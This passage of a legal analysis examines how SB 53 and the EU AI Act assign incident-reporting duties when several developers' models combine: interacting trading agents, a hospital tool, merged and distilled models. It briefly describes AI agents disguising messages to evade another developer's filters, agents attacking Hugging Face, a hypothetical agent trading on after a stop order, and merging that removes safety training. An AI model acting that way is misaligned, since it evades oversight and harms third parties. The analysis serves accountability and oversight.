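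- An agent running on P's model disguises its messages so that Q's filters let them through to Q's model. The category does not apply, because P's model has deceived somebody else's developer.

The last case may be the most dangerous, because the developer whose safeguards failed may not know which model defeated them. SB 53 doesn't require either developer to report it unless it also leads to harm under another category. The exemption for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so if a model deceived its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the incident could still fall within the deception category.

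### Scenarios A and B

SB 53 does not require the harm to happen in California, so P and Q, both based there, may also have to report the same European blackout and patient's death to Cal OES.

| Category | Scenario A: the trading agents | Scenario B: the hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | One death, and no listed conduct by either model | One death, and no listed conduct by either model |
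| Lost control | Arguable, but each agent kept to the limits its firm had set | No, because a nurse received the proposed dose and gave it |
| Weights | Nobody tampered with them | Nobody tampered with them |
| Deception | Neither agent deceived its developer | Neither model deceived its developer |

Whether P and Q must report Scenario A depends on the meaning of "loss of control". The agents fit the committee's description almost perfectly, since they harmed somebody while no person was directly controlling them. But on the author's reading, the two trading firms had decided to let their agents trade alone, and the agents did roughly what the firms had set them up to do, so neither P nor Q must report.

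That would change if one firm had noticed the spiral and ordered its agent to stop, but the agent had kept trading. The firm would then have lost control of the agent, and the developer of the agent's model would have to report the patient's death. On the wider reading of "pertaining to", the other developer would have to report it too, because its model ran the other agent in the spiral.

Even if the blackout had killed 60 people, it would not have fallen under the catastrophe category, because withholding electricity from a market is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Lawmakers did not include market manipulation in the category's list of conduct.

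Scenario B is easier to decide. The tool made a bad recommendation, a person acted on it and a patient died, but no model was out of control. The incident would not become reportable even if the same fault killed 60 patients in 60 hospitals, because medical error is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

The reporting duties for the same death therefore differ between the EU and California. Any death can count as a serious incident in the EU, so on the author's reading both P and Q must report Scenario B there. SB 53 doesn't cover most deaths unless a model got out of control or somebody tampered with its weights. The AI Office could receive two reports about the patient, and Cal OES would have no right to either. The patient's family could still write to Cal OES, but a report must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the family would have none to give.

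### Fifteen days from what?

The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". This most naturally means learning the facts that make the event a critical safety incident, including the size of the harm and the part the developer's own model played. On this reading, if P learns on 1 May that its agents took part in the attack on the payments company, and the company announces on 20 May that its losses have passed $1 billion, P's report is due on 4 June. On a stricter reading, P discovered the incident on 1 May and had to report it by 16 May, before anyone knew that it was large enough to count.

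Q may have read about the billion-dollar loss in May but not learned until July that its model was involved. It makes more sense to start the reporting period in July, because the duty covers only incidents pertaining to Q's models, even though Q literally discovered the incident in May.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's "reasonable likelihood" test, so a developer that only suspects a link can say that it has not discovered anything yet. The law also imposes no general duty to search for incidents, but large frontier developers have an indirect one, because they must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If P promises in its framework to investigate harm in products that combine its model with others, it breaks the law by failing to do so.

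The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is more naturally read as only shortening the deadline for incidents that the developer already has to report. The Assembly committee evidently understood it that way, because its example is a developer that detects that "their model" helped to develop a bioweapon. However, the rule's wording, unlike that of the 15-day rule, is not limited to incidents pertaining to the developer's own models. Read literally, it would require P to alert the authorities within a day of discovering that Q's model was about to cause deaths. A company that knew of such a danger would presumably call the police under either reading.

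The urgent notice goes to the authority appropriate to the incident, which may not be Cal OES. P might call the local police while Q contacts a federal agency. According to the Assembly committee, a developer that has alerted law enforcement still has 15 days to report to Cal OES, so the urgent notice does not replace the ordinary one.

Scenario B shows a gap in the rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. If the hospital tool is still in use and could kill another patient tomorrow, that alone does not start the 24 hours. SB 53 does not require a warning in that case, though other laws may.

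### What the developer has to say, and what silence costs

A report to Cal OES must cover four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The Code of Practice lists nine items, including the model involved. California's list does not include the model's name, the cause, or any other developer, so P could file a complete report on the payments attack without mentioning Q. If P later learns that Q's agents destroyed the records, it "may" file an amended report but does not have to.

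Under SB 53, however, what a frontier developer says about the catastrophic risk that its own models pose must not be false or misleading in any material way, unless the developer spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. P would probably violate this rule if it knew that its agents had broken in but told Cal OES that Q's agents had done everything. The rule less clearly covers false statements that are only about Q's model.

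SB 53 encourages developers to report "critical safety incidents" that pertain to smaller models, but every category of critical safety incident involves a frontier model. Taken literally, then, the encouragement applies only when a frontier model did what the category describes and a smaller model was also involved. This is probably a drafting accident. The Assembly committee records that lawmakers had recently removed smaller models from the bill, and they may not have adjusted the encouragement to match. Even so, the law explicitly encourages the developer of a smaller model to report if that model helped a frontier model carry out an attack.

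Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty. If P and Q both fail to report, each faces a separate penalty of up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

Employees may do more than the penalty to prevent incidents from going unreported. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn the Attorney General about certain dangers. For this purpose, its definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models of any size. A safety engineer at Q could therefore be protected when warning about a smaller model whose incidents Q is encouraged but not required to report. The protection does not cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill.

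### The law since it took effect

The text of the reporting duty appears unchanged since Newsom signed it. The most relevant proposal to change it came in August 2026 from OpenAI, which had opposed the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Another developer is a third party, so the amendment would partly cover the case in which P's model defeats Q's safeguards. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, concerns monitoring and does not clearly add a new kind of incident to the reporting duty.

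The request followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A Cal OES official told Mission Local that the attack had not met SB 53's threshold. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, concluded that three of the four categories did not apply to the attack and doubted that the fourth, deception, did. It also thought the catastrophe threshold was far too high for a reporting duty that places little burden on developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called choosing a narrower law over his earlier bill a mistake.

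Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither changes what a developer must report. One sets up a framework for auditing AI systems and models, and the other creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Legislature's 2026 session ended on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to sign bills, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

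There is no sign of official guidance on shared incidents either. Cal OES's reporting page repeats parts of the law without explaining "pertaining to", "materially contribute" or "loss of control". In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still described California as at the beginning of implementation and listed how to handle incident information among the choices the state had yet to make.

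The state's one scheduled review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its recommendations could change which companies have to report. Since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, a court would most likely settle what counts as a critical safety incident in a case against a large developer that did not report. The Attorney General would first have to learn from someone else that there was anything to report.

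## Do the companies that combine the models have to report?

Companies that combine the models never have to report in California and don't yet have to in the EU. From December 2027, the EU will require some companies that build products on other developers' models to report serious incidents to national authorities, but only if the product is in the AI Act's high-risk class. That rule will change little in the two scenarios discussed so far. Nobody combined the models in Scenario A. A software company did in Scenario B, but on the author's reading the Act still won't require it to report the patient's death.

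### What the maker of a high-risk product owes

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (European Commission, *Article 73*). It has at most 15 days, or 10 if somebody died, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or broke EU law on a scale that harmed people in several countries.

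Suppose a company sells ambulance services a tool in which P's model summarises emergency calls and Q's model ranks the summaries by urgency. P's model leaves out a caller's chest pain, Q's model ranks the call low, and the caller dies before help arrives. Ranking emergency calls is a high-risk use under the Act. P and Q can each argue that the other's model caused the death, but the company can't make that argument because it is the provider of the whole tool. It also has both the summary and the ranking, so it can see what each model did.

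The ambulance service is the tool's deployer. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The provider here is the company that sells the tool, so the ambulance service does not have to tell P or Q.

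A deployer can also become a provider. If the ambulance service had bought a general chatbot and turned it into a ranking tool, Article 25 would make the service the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chatbot's original provider would then have to help the service, for instance by disclosing known ways the chatbot fails. The original provider would be exempt if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

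### Several causes, one form

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. The cause can be indirect. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a physician who relies on that reading gives the patient the wrong treatment.

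This is the but-for test. The draft does not cover reports by P and Q, but it gives some support to the wide reading of "causes" for them too, because the model providers' duty uses the same definition of "serious incident".

The European Commission's draft guidance is less helpful for agents that do harm only through each other. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and says "incident" and "malfunctioning" differ mostly in emphasis. The agents in Scenario A performed roughly as planned. This counts against the author's view that each of them had an incident, because that view depends on "incident" covering more than "malfunctioning". But the draft's examples include "unexpected system behaviour". A footnote also quotes a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that covers harm from the use of "one or more AI systems",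 and the Commission says it wants to align with the OECD's framework where possible.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that only one system contributes to each incident. Two of them work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact. The paper cites the German fuel market, where prices rose as pricing algorithms reacted to one another without explicit coordination. It calls for the guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can come from a system interacting with other AI systems.

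The draft never discusses this, as they say, but the gap is smaller than they suggest because the but-for test does not require a system to be the only cause. The draft does limit causation to a system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the Act's definition of such misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting merely because another company's agent was involved.

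A bigger problem is that the form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has no field for the AI models inside a system. Its "Model" box is next to boxes for the catalogue, serial and lot numbers, so it evidently refers to the product's model rather than an AI model. The ambulance tool's provider could name P and Q in the free-text boxes on what went wrong and why. But it could instead write only that "the summarising component" left out a symptom, and the authority would not learn from the form that P was involved.

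### What P and Q owe the company

The company that built the ambulance tool can see what each model received and returned, but it may need P's help to find out why the chest pain disappeared. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider must investigate serious incidents, so the agreement should cover help with an investigation. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The July 2026 amendments made breaches of the written agreement requirement finable.

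Article 25 does not require the company to tell P or Q about the death. Unless their contracts require it, P and Q might first hear of the death from the AI Office or a newspaper, and until then they may have no reason to report it.

Article 73 also leaves a gap in preserving evidence. A provider may not alter its system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities, and the draft lists software updates to the components involved as something to consider. But this rule applies to the company that built the tool, and P's model may well run on P's servers. P could replace the version involved the next morning in a routine update without breaking Article 73, and the company might then be unable to reproduce the faulty summary.

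### When do these duties begin?

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission missed that date. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In August 2026, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft, and there is no sign that the Commission has finished it since.

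The July 2026 amendments postponed both the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 25 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the ambulance tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

The amendments did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the provisions they delayed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page reproduces the general rule that the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions, and its *Article 73* page gives the same starting date. On that reading, the company that makes the ambulance tool would already have to report.

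The later dates seem right. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka also gives the later dates for incident reporting, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list high-risk systems among the rules whose enforcement began in August 2026.

Even after those dates, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A company could sell a tool in 2026, leave its design unchanged and never owe an Article 73 report for it. Replacing P's model with a competitor's might count as a significant change, but the amended text does not specify this. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. That would include the ambulance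 tool if public ambulance services use it.

### Scenarios A and B

Article 73 requires no report for a product outside the high-risk class, however much harm it does. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Providers describe the intended purpose themselves.

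The hospital tool in Scenario B proposes drug doses, so it is almost certainly a medical device and probably needs an outside assessment. That would make it high-risk from August 2028. But for medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only for infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The draft narrows this further, to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. One omitted diagnosis would not have to be reported, but a pattern of omitting diagnoses for patients of one ethnic group might.

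So the software company would not have to report the death under Article 73, even though the draft's example of the misread medical image is almost the same case. Instead, the company would have to report the death to national authorities under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It is less clear whether the hospital must inform the software company under Article 26. That article has no exception for medical devices, but the limit in Article 73 refers to "the notification of serious incidents" in general and could cover the hospital's notice too.

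In Scenario A, each trading firm controlled only its own agent, and nobody was responsible for the combination. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes how risks in multi-agent systems emerge from interactions when agents are in use, while the factors behind them are spread among the companies that make the models, build the systems and configure them.

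Neither agent is likely to be high-risk under the Act. Its category for electricity supply covers safety components. According to the recitals to the July 2026 amendments, a safety function must be part of a system's intended purpose, and a trading agent's purpose is to make money. The argument that the agents are high-risk relies on the other half of the definition of a safety component, which includes components whose failure endangers people. An agent that can help black out a city might fit that description, but the author doubts that an agent bidding in a market is a component of the grid.

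Even if it were, the firms might not have to report the death. Article 73 limits reports to fundamental-rights infringements when the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and the draft treats electricity supply as a sector where such duties exist. The article's wording is narrower, because the limit applies only if the provider itself has those duties. A software company that only sold an agent to a trading firm might not have them, and would then have to report the death.

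The grid operator would probably report the blackout under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities, which gives operators of essential services 24 hours to report a significant disruption. It could do so without knowing that any AI agent had been trading. Besides P and Q, the parties most likely to report are the grid operator in Scenario A and the software company in Scenario B, both under laws that are not about AI.

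### Two authorities

Where Article 73 does apply, the company behind the ambulance tool reports to its national authority, while P and Q report to the AI Office. Since July 2026, the Act has made an exception for certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems covered by the exception report to the AI Office. If P had built the ambulance tool on its own model alone, it would send both kinds of report to the AI Office. If P had combined its model with Q's, the Act does not make clear where the Article 73 report would go. The author would send it to the national authority, because P did not develop both models.

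The Act provides one link between the two routes. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so reports from the company, P and Q should all reach the same institution. Model providers must also report to national authorities "as appropriate". But nobody has to check whether the reports describe the same death, and if the company's form does not name P or Q, officials may have little more than a date and a place to match them by. The draft guidance's section on the Commission's role is still a one-line note about informing other authorities and an alert system.

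### California

SB 53 imposes no reporting duty on companies that only combine or use other developers' models. The trading firms in Scenario A and the software company and hospital in Scenario B may report through the public channel, but they have the same standing there as the patient's relatives and would be no better able to show that the death was a critical safety incident.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain, among other things, that the European draft gives users, researchers and civil society no structured way to report. California's public channel addresses that complaint. The payments company, for instance, might find traces of both developers' agents in its logs after the attack, and could send Cal OES an account of the entire attack. Cal OES must review the reports from P and Q, which may each describe only that developer's agents, but it doesn't have to read the payments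 company's report.

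## Who is responsible for reporting when the model itself was merged from several developers' models?

The author reads both the EU AI Act and SB 53 as requiring reports from the developers of the original models, but not from the person who merged them. This is odd, because the original developers may never have heard of the merged model. Both laws assign responsibility for a model largely by how much computing went into it, and merging takes almost none. On the rival reading, the merged model belongs to none of them, and nobody has to report.

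Call the person who merged P's and Q's models in Scenario C "M".

### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If p is a weight in P's model and q is the weight in the same position in Q's model, the new weight w is

w = a × p + (1 − a) × q

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets P's share. Suppose a is 0.5, three of P's weights are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5, and the matching weights in Q's model are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. The merged model's weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, each halfway between the two weights it came from.

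Another method starts from two models that companies have fine-tuned from the same base model. M subtracts the base weight b from each fine-tuned weight, which leaves only the change that fine-tuning made, and adds both changes to the base:

w = b + (p − b) + (q − b)

If b is 0.5, p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, the changes are +0.2 and −0.1, and the new weight is 0.6. M can also subtract a change to remove a behavior. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way to remove toxic language and stereotypes. Subtraction could presumably also remove safety training.

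M can also assemble a model from parts of other models. A language model is a stack of layers, each passing its output to the next, so M could take the first 40 layers from P's model and the last 40 from Q's.

Averaging works only if the models have the same architecture, meaning the same number of weights in the same arrangement, because each weight needs a counterpart. The models usually need a common ancestor too, because models trained separately can store the same skill in different places, and averaging them then mixes weights that do unrelated jobs. Some methods line up the models first to avoid this. *AlignMerge* (2025), a paper on keeping merged models safe, mentions one that relies on the fact that a network's internal units can swap places without changing what the network does. P and Q trained their models separately, so M would have had to use a method like this or join layers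 instead.

Merging models by averaging their weights requires no training. Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 3 × 10^11 operations in total. A laptop can do that in seconds, though reading the files takes longer.

Distillation also builds one model from another. A developer collects many answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar answers. The two models share no weights and can have completely different architectures. Unlike merging, distillation requires training and therefore substantial computing.

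### Do merged models stay safe?

According to the survey, a merged model made from two models that companies had trained on human preferences often scores higher than either original on overall measures of those preferences.

The safety of merged models is less reliable. *AlignMerge* reports that Hammoud and colleagues tested popular merging recipes and found that they could produce badly misaligned models (models that behave in ways their developers tried to prevent), even when each original was safe. Their best-known conclusion, "one bad model spoils the bunch", is about a different case, in which one original is already misaligned and dominates the result. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) worked more often on merged models of this kind, which also produced more toxic text. Their scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so someone who checked only those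 scores would have missed the problem.

Some methods reduce the damage. SafeMerge, which *AlignMerge* also describes, compares each layer of a fine-tuned model with a safe reference model and reverts the layers that have moved too far from it. It consistently reduced harmful outputs on versions of the open models Llama-2 and Qwen, with almost no loss of usefulness, but M is not obliged to use it.

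P can say that its own model would have refused to carry out the cyberattack, and may well be right. But P will find it hard to say that nobody could have foreseen the loss of those refusals, because this research has been published.

### The Commission's one-third test

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another person's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, the range of tasks it can perform or the systemic risk it poses. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

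Suppose P trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations and Q with 2 × 10^26. A third of P's figure is 10^26. M's merge took 3 × 10^11 operations, so it falls short by a factor of more than 300 trillion. It also falls far short of a third of Q's smaller figure.

If M does not know how much computing P used and cannot estimate it, a fixed figure replaces one-third of P's computing. For models with systemic risk, that figure is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. M still used about 10 trillion times less computing than that.

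The Commission does not appear to have revised the test. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no later edition in May 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments to the Act, mentions no change to the rule for modifiers. The 10^25 threshold on which the fixed figure is based may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the Commission had not committed to an update by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A higher threshold would raise the fixed figure and leave M further below it.

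### Can a computing test fit a merge?

The Commission's reason for using the amount of computing as its measure does not apply to merging. The guidelines explain that modifying a model typically means training it on additional data, so the amount of computing shows roughly how much data was added relative to the model's size. A merge involves no new data. With the same 3 × 10^11 operations, M could change a model's behavior drastically or, by setting P's share to 0.99, barely change it.

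M could argue that the test is simple and is meant to protect small actors. Without it, a student who averages two open models for fun might have to notify the Commission, evaluate the result for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, which sounds more like a rule than an indication.

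One of two ways around the test is to count the computing that M inherited. Under the annex to the guidelines, when somebody creates a model by merging weights, the computing that trained those weights counts towards the new model's total. If adding Q's model to P's is the modification, and its computing includes the 2 × 10^26 operations that trained Q's weights, it comes to two-thirds of P's figure and M is a provider.

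But this gives strange results when the models differ in size. If P had used 9 × 10^26 operations, adding Q's model to P's would come to 22% of the original, and adding P's model to Q's would come to 450%, even though the merged weights are the same either way. The annex also says only that inherited computing counts when deciding whether a *model* has systemic risk. The one-third test concerns computing used for the modification, and M did not use Q's computing.

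The other argument is that M has developed a new model rather than modified an existing one, because the guidelines refer to an "original model" in the singular and a merge has two. On this view, M becomes the new model's provider under the Act's ordinary definition by placing it on the market under M's own name. This is the better argument because it fits the Commission's underlying principle of significant change and avoids having to choose which model came first.

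Even then, M must have placed the model on the market. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and a free model can qualify. However, the Act requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that publishes a merged model to attract customers meets that condition, but a hobbyist might not.

The author thinks M is probably not a provider for now. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and M is so far below its criterion that a case against M looks unlikely. The merged model, with 5 × 10^26 operations behind it, is far above the threshold for systemic risk. The result would be even stranger if two originals were trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each. Neither would be above 10^25 but their merger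 would be, so the Act would presume systemic risk in a model that may have no provider.

### Scenario C in the EU

Assume the cyberattack did its damage in the EU. More than $1 billion in destroyed property is serious harm to property, so the remaining question is whether P and Q must report it.

P's best argument is that the merged model isn't P's. P never put its name on the merged model and cannot update or withdraw it, and after an averaging merge the model may contain no weight that P chose. Under the guidelines, later development counts as part of the same model only when the provider does the work or somebody does it on the provider's behalf, and "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model". Q can argue the same, and if both are right and M isn't a provider either, nobody has to report.

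The reply begins with the guidelines, which make someone who heavily modifies a model responsible because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that smaller modifications are foreseeable and that the original provider's risk assessment should cover them. The FAQ likewise says that not every modification should count as creating a new model, and a merged model that is not new must still be one of the existing models.

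That reply works better for fine-tuning than for merging. A lightly fine-tuned version of P's model can remain P's model, but a merged model would have to remain both P's and Q's, and neither the Act nor the guidelines describe a model with two unconnected providers.

P may have to report the incident even if the merged model belongs to somebody else. On the author's reading, the reporting duty covers incidents that the use of a provider's own model helped to cause. M used P's model to make the merged model. Without P's model, this merged model would not have existed and the attack probably would not have happened, so P's model was a cause. The words "directly or indirectly" in the Code of Practice support this argument.

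P doesn't have to report until it has reason to suspect that its model contributed to the incident. This limits the burden on companies that publish their weights, which can't watch the thousands of people who might alter their models. Releasing the model for free does not exempt P, since the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

On the author's reading, both P and Q must report the incident in Scenario C to the AI Office. The argument is weaker than in Scenario B, where both models ran inside the hospital's tool. It would weaken further if M had taken 99% of the merged model from P and 1% from Q, because the attack would probably have gone ahead without Q's share.

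If a court decided that M was a provider, M would have to file a third report, and nothing in the guidelines would release P and Q from filing theirs.

### California's two counts

SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define both frontier models and frontier developers. A merged model can meet the first definition even if the developer who merged it doesn't meet the second.

For models, the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The merged model in Scenario C easily exceeds the threshold, since P's training run alone took 3 × 10^26 operations. Those operations still count even though M only did arithmetic to produce the merged model, because its weights came from training. If copying or averaging weights reset the count to zero, anyone could turn a frontier model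 into an ordinary one by changing it slightly.

The count is less clear if the originals were smaller. If P and Q had each used 6 × 10^25 operations, the merged model would pass 10^26 only if both runs counted, and SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular. Under the EU annex, the computing behind all the combined weights counts. Neither text covers the case where both originals descend from one base model. It would make sense to count the base once, since that computing happened only once.

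Whether someone is a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train a frontier model. M used 3 × 10^11 operations and trained nothing, which suggests that it is not one. One could argue that M inherits P's computing power here too, because this definition refers back to the technical specifications for frontier models, which include the original run. But that reading would make anyone who briefly fine-tunes a large open model a frontier developer, and it would make the words "the person has used" redundant. It would also conflict with the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

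With P's model at 3 × 10^26 operations and Q's at 2 × 10^26, the counts come out as follows.

| Question | Operations that count | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: does the merged model have systemic risk? | 5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Presumed yes |
| EU: is M its provider? | 3 × 10^11 | 10^26, a third of P's figure | Probably not |
| California: is it a frontier model? | At least 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
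| California: is M a frontier developer? | 3 × 10^11 | 10^26 | No |

### Scenario C in California

M has no duty to report to Cal OES. SB 53 also encourages reports of incidents with smaller models, but only from frontier developers, so M could report only as a member of the public.

P and Q are frontier developers. The event fits the catastrophe category because a frontier model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage. Each developer must report if deploying its own model contributed materially to that damage and the incident "pertains to" that model.

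The strongest evidence that the original developers must report is SB 53's definition of "deploy", which includes making a model available to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". M's merge is exactly this kind of use, so P can't say that M's use of its weights was unrelated to its own deployment. If M gave the two models equal shares in the merge, it is also hard to call either contribution immaterial.

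P could reply that "its frontier models" means the models it trained, and that the incident pertains to M's model. But an incident can arguably pertain to both, since "pertaining to" is a loose phrase and the merged model consists of P's and Q's weights. P could also argue that its weights supplied ordinary language skills and Q's supplied the hacking. This is a serious argument about material contribution, and a fair one if P's model was bad at hacking. But averaging the weights leaves no separate part that belongs to P. P could support the claim only by testing its original model, and the result would not prove what its weights did after M mixed them with Q's.

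On the author's reading, both P and Q must report. On the rival reading, the merged model is a frontier model but no frontier developer is responsible for it, so Cal OES receives a report only if P, Q, M or somebody else submits one voluntarily.

When the original models are smaller, that outcome doesn't depend on which reading is right. If P and Q had each used 6 × 10^25 operations and had never trained a larger model, neither would be a frontier developer. The merged model might still be a frontier model, but nobody would owe California a report.

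### More common ways of combining models

Many merges are simpler than Scenario C and combine versions of one base model. Suppose Q had fine-tuned P's open model with 10^24 operations and published the result, and M had merged that version with P's own. Q's fine-tuning would have used about 0.3% of the computing P had used, so under the Commission's test Q would not have become the provider of its version. Although the merge would include both companies' work, only P would have to report in the EU.

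In California, Q's 10^24 operations do not make it a frontier developer. But if Q is already one because of another model, its version of P's model could be one of "its frontier models". The version counts as a frontier model because its total operations include P's original training run. Q would then have to report if its version contributed materially to the incident. Two companies that did the same fine-tuning could therefore have different duties because one of them had already trained a larger model.

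Distillation is more likely to result in no report. Suppose a company trains a student model with 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 10^24 to generate training answers from P's model. The Commission's annex counts the computing used to generate non-public answers, but not the computing used to train the teacher. The student's total is 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, even though training its teacher took 3 × 10^26. The Commission could still designate the student as having systemic risk.

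If the student carries out the attack in Scenario C, its developer has no duty to report to the AI Office unless the Commission has designated it. P might have a duty if a but-for test counts the answers that P's model gave during the student's training as a cause of the attack. The author thinks this link is normally too remote, because P's model was not running and none of its weights were in the student. The case for a duty would be stronger if the student had learned its hacking skills mainly from those answers.

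Under California's SB 53, the student is not a frontier model. It was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the teacher's training compute doesn't count toward that total because the student copied the teacher's answers and was not made by modifying a "preceding foundation model." Since no frontier model carried out the attack in Scenario C, the attack is not a critical safety incident, and neither P nor the student's developer has to report it.

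## Can a developer tell that its model was involved?

A developer can often find out what its own model did, but its records will rarely show that this was part of an incident involving other developers' models. This can affect when it must report, because the Code of Practice's duty starts with a reasonable suspicion and California's 15-day reporting period starts with discovery.

### What a developer can see

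What P can see depends mainly on where its model runs. If customers reach the model through P's own service, every request and answer passes through P's servers, so P can record them along with the time and the customer's account. When the customer is running an agent, a request can include the firm's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the results of programs it has used. But P does not see what the firm's software does with the answer. If P's model answers that the firm should offer 400 megawatts (MW) of electricity, P's record does not show whether the offer reached the market.

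P may see less than this if it has promised a customer to delete requests quickly, or if it sells the model through a cloud company that handles the requests itself. Somebody also has to look at the records. Automated screening for misuse might catch a request for malware, but it would not flag an offer to sell electricity.

If somebody downloads P's open weights and runs them on their own computers, P cannot see any of that use. In Scenario C, the merged model could run for months without P receiving a request.

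P never sees what happens on Q's side. The input to P's model may include text that Q's model wrote, but normally nothing marks that text as written by an AI model, let alone by Q's.

### Scenario A in two logs

Suppose the two trading firms in Scenario A use P's and Q's models through the developers' own services. These invented entries show what each developer might have on record for the minutes before the blackout.

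| Time | P's log | Q's log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Input: 400 MW available, other sellers asking €62. Output: offer all of it at €58 | No entry |
| 14:01 | No entry | Input: lowest offer down from €62 to €58. Output: hold back 150 MW until prices recover |
| 14:02 | Input: 150 MW less on offer. Output: hold back 100 MW in case other sellers expect lower prices | No entry |
| 14:03 | No entry | Input: another 100 MW gone. Output: hold back 200 MW more |
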